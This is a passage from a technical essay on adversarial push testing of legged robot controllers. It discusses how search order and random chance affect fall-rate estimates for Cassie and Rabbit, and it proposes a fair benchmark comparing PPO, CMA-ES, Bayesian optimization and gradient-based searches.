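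Starting with the strongest pushes isn't always best either. As noted earlier, while slowing down at 0.2 m/s under the first controller, Cassie withstood a sideways force of 20 N but fell under 10 N. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives similar examples from two-legged robots. One survived 100 trials of a 40 N push along its direction of travel combined with 25 N from the left, but fell in 5 of 10 when the 25 N came from the right. In another test, a robot survived at least 100 trials at each of three speeds, including 0 and 0.4 m/s, but fell in 2 of 5 at 0.2 m/s.

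These results show that robots can respond unevenly to pushes, but not that all searches are equally good. Real robots obey physics, and engineers design them to stay upright, so they are not a uniform sample of all imaginable robots. If the four pushes in the earlier example differ only in strength, and each robot falls to every push above some threshold, only 5 of the 16 robots are possible. The strongest push topples four of those five and the weakest topples one, so the order of testing matters a great deal.

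Weng and colleagues accept much of this. They call completely arbitrary systems rare in practice and say the theorem is not valid for their own driving tests, because a car can't move sideways or accelerate at will. They also describe the reversal between 10 N and 20 N as rare for good controllers. They don't count successful adaptive searches as counterexamples to the theorem, because those searches ran on highly structured systems. But they expect the theorem to become more relevant as robots grow more complex.

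The physics reply seems right for a single push on flat ground, where nearby pushes usually have similar effects and CMA-ES or a Gaussian process can exploit this. It is weaker for sequences timed to footfalls, where a small change can determine whether a foot slips. In either case, the number of samples a method needs on one controller is evidence about that controller and others like it.

### Repeating a test can reverse the ranking

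Chance can change the result even when the robot, disturbances and method are fixed. Capito and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of Rabbit, a two-legged robot that moves only forwards and backwards. They compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning with one based on a simplified model of walking. They applied a force between −20 and 80 N that switched on and off up to ten times a second, and used importance sampling to convert the falls into a fall rate.

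Each test stopped when its estimate of the fall rate looked precise enough, with a margin of error below 13% of the estimate. The team ran this test 35 times on each controller and compared every result for one with every result for the other. The learned controller had the higher fall rate in most of the 1,225 pairs, but the order was reversed in 35. If two laboratories had each tested a different controller once, they would have had about a 3% chance of naming the wrong one as safer.

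That 3% is uncertain because the pairs are not independent. A single unusually low estimate for the learned controller could produce all 35 reversals, because it is paired with each of the 35 estimates for the other controller.

The number of samples such a test needs also varies. When the team repeated a published driving test 100 times on one program, they got 100 different risk estimates, and the longest attempt took nearly 90,000 simulated tests. For another program, the longest took about 4,000. If the stopping rule depends on the results, the number of samples depends partly on the system being tested.

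Capito and colleagues propose fixing the number of rollouts in advance, at 10,939 for Rabbit, and rounding each estimate to one of a few values agreed before the test. All 35 repeats on each controller then gave the same estimate. This repeatability came with a loss of detail. Their settings put the values 29 percentage points apart, so controllers with fall rates of 5% and 20% could receive the same estimate.

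They limit their conclusions to importance sampling. But searches for a single fall have the same weakness, because they also start from random candidates or random network weights. If each method is run only once, we can't tell whether one needed fewer samples because its algorithm is better or because it had a lucky start.

### A fair four-way experiment

No published study compares all four families of methods on a legged robot, but such an experiment would be practical. It could use the 33 kg humanoid of the running example and eight fully trained neural-network controllers produced by different training methods, two for tuning and six for the test. All methods should use the same differentiable simulator, which should keep contact hard in the rollout and soften it, if at all, only when computing the gradient.

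The experiment has two parts, and in each part every family sets the same numbers:

1. **A single push.** Each method sets the four numbers of version A, with at most 10,000 rollouts. For each controller, the tester first adjusts the force limit until about one random push in 10,000 causes a fall. Random testing then has a 63% chance of success, which leaves room for a method to do better or worse.
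2. **A force that reacts to the robot.** Each method sets the weights of the same simple program, which multiplies 48 readings by adjustable weights to produce the two forces of version B. With one constant per force, that makes 98 numbers. PPO, CMA-ES, Bayesian optimization with local models, and simulator gradients can all adjust them. The force limit starts at the highest value at which a million random rollouts cause no fall. If no method topples a controller, the tester raises the limit by a fifth and reruns them all.

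Giving every method the same program separates the effect of the algorithm from the advantage of reacting to the robot. PPO normally trains a larger network, so the results for PPO with a larger network could be reported separately.

The comparison adds random testing as a fifth method. In the second part, random testing should include forces held constant for a second at a time. Each method gets 20 tuning searches on the two spare controllers, and then its settings are final. The published account includes those searches and any hand-made scoring rules.

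Every method then runs 20 times on each of the six test controllers, from different random starts. A run in the second part ends after 400,000 rollouts or two hours on one graphics card, whichever comes first. At the speed of the Cassie terrain search, two hours allow about 500,000 rollouts, so most methods would reach the rollout limit first. Methods that work in small batches would run out of time instead, and the results should show this disadvantage. The 600 searches would take at most 1,200 hours on one card, or just over six days on eight.

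A fall counts only if the disturbance topples the robot in at least half of 20 fresh rollouts, and those rollouts count towards the total used by the method that proposed it. The main result for each controller is the share of all runs that have found such a fall after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, including runs that never find one in the denominator. A second chart plots this share against time. If all 20 of a method's runs on a controller succeed, its true success rate on that controller is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. Further columns can give the number of failure modes and the share of falls that pass the artefact checks.

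To measure the effect of reusing earlier search results, engineers retrain each controller on the falls found, then run every method twice more, once from scratch and once from its earlier result.

The results should stay separate for each controller, because an average could hide a reversal like the one seen on Cassie. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all six controllers only about 3% of the time, so winning on all six would be fair evidence of a general advantage. A four-to-two split would not be enough evidence, and the next step would be to find out what the two exceptions have in common.
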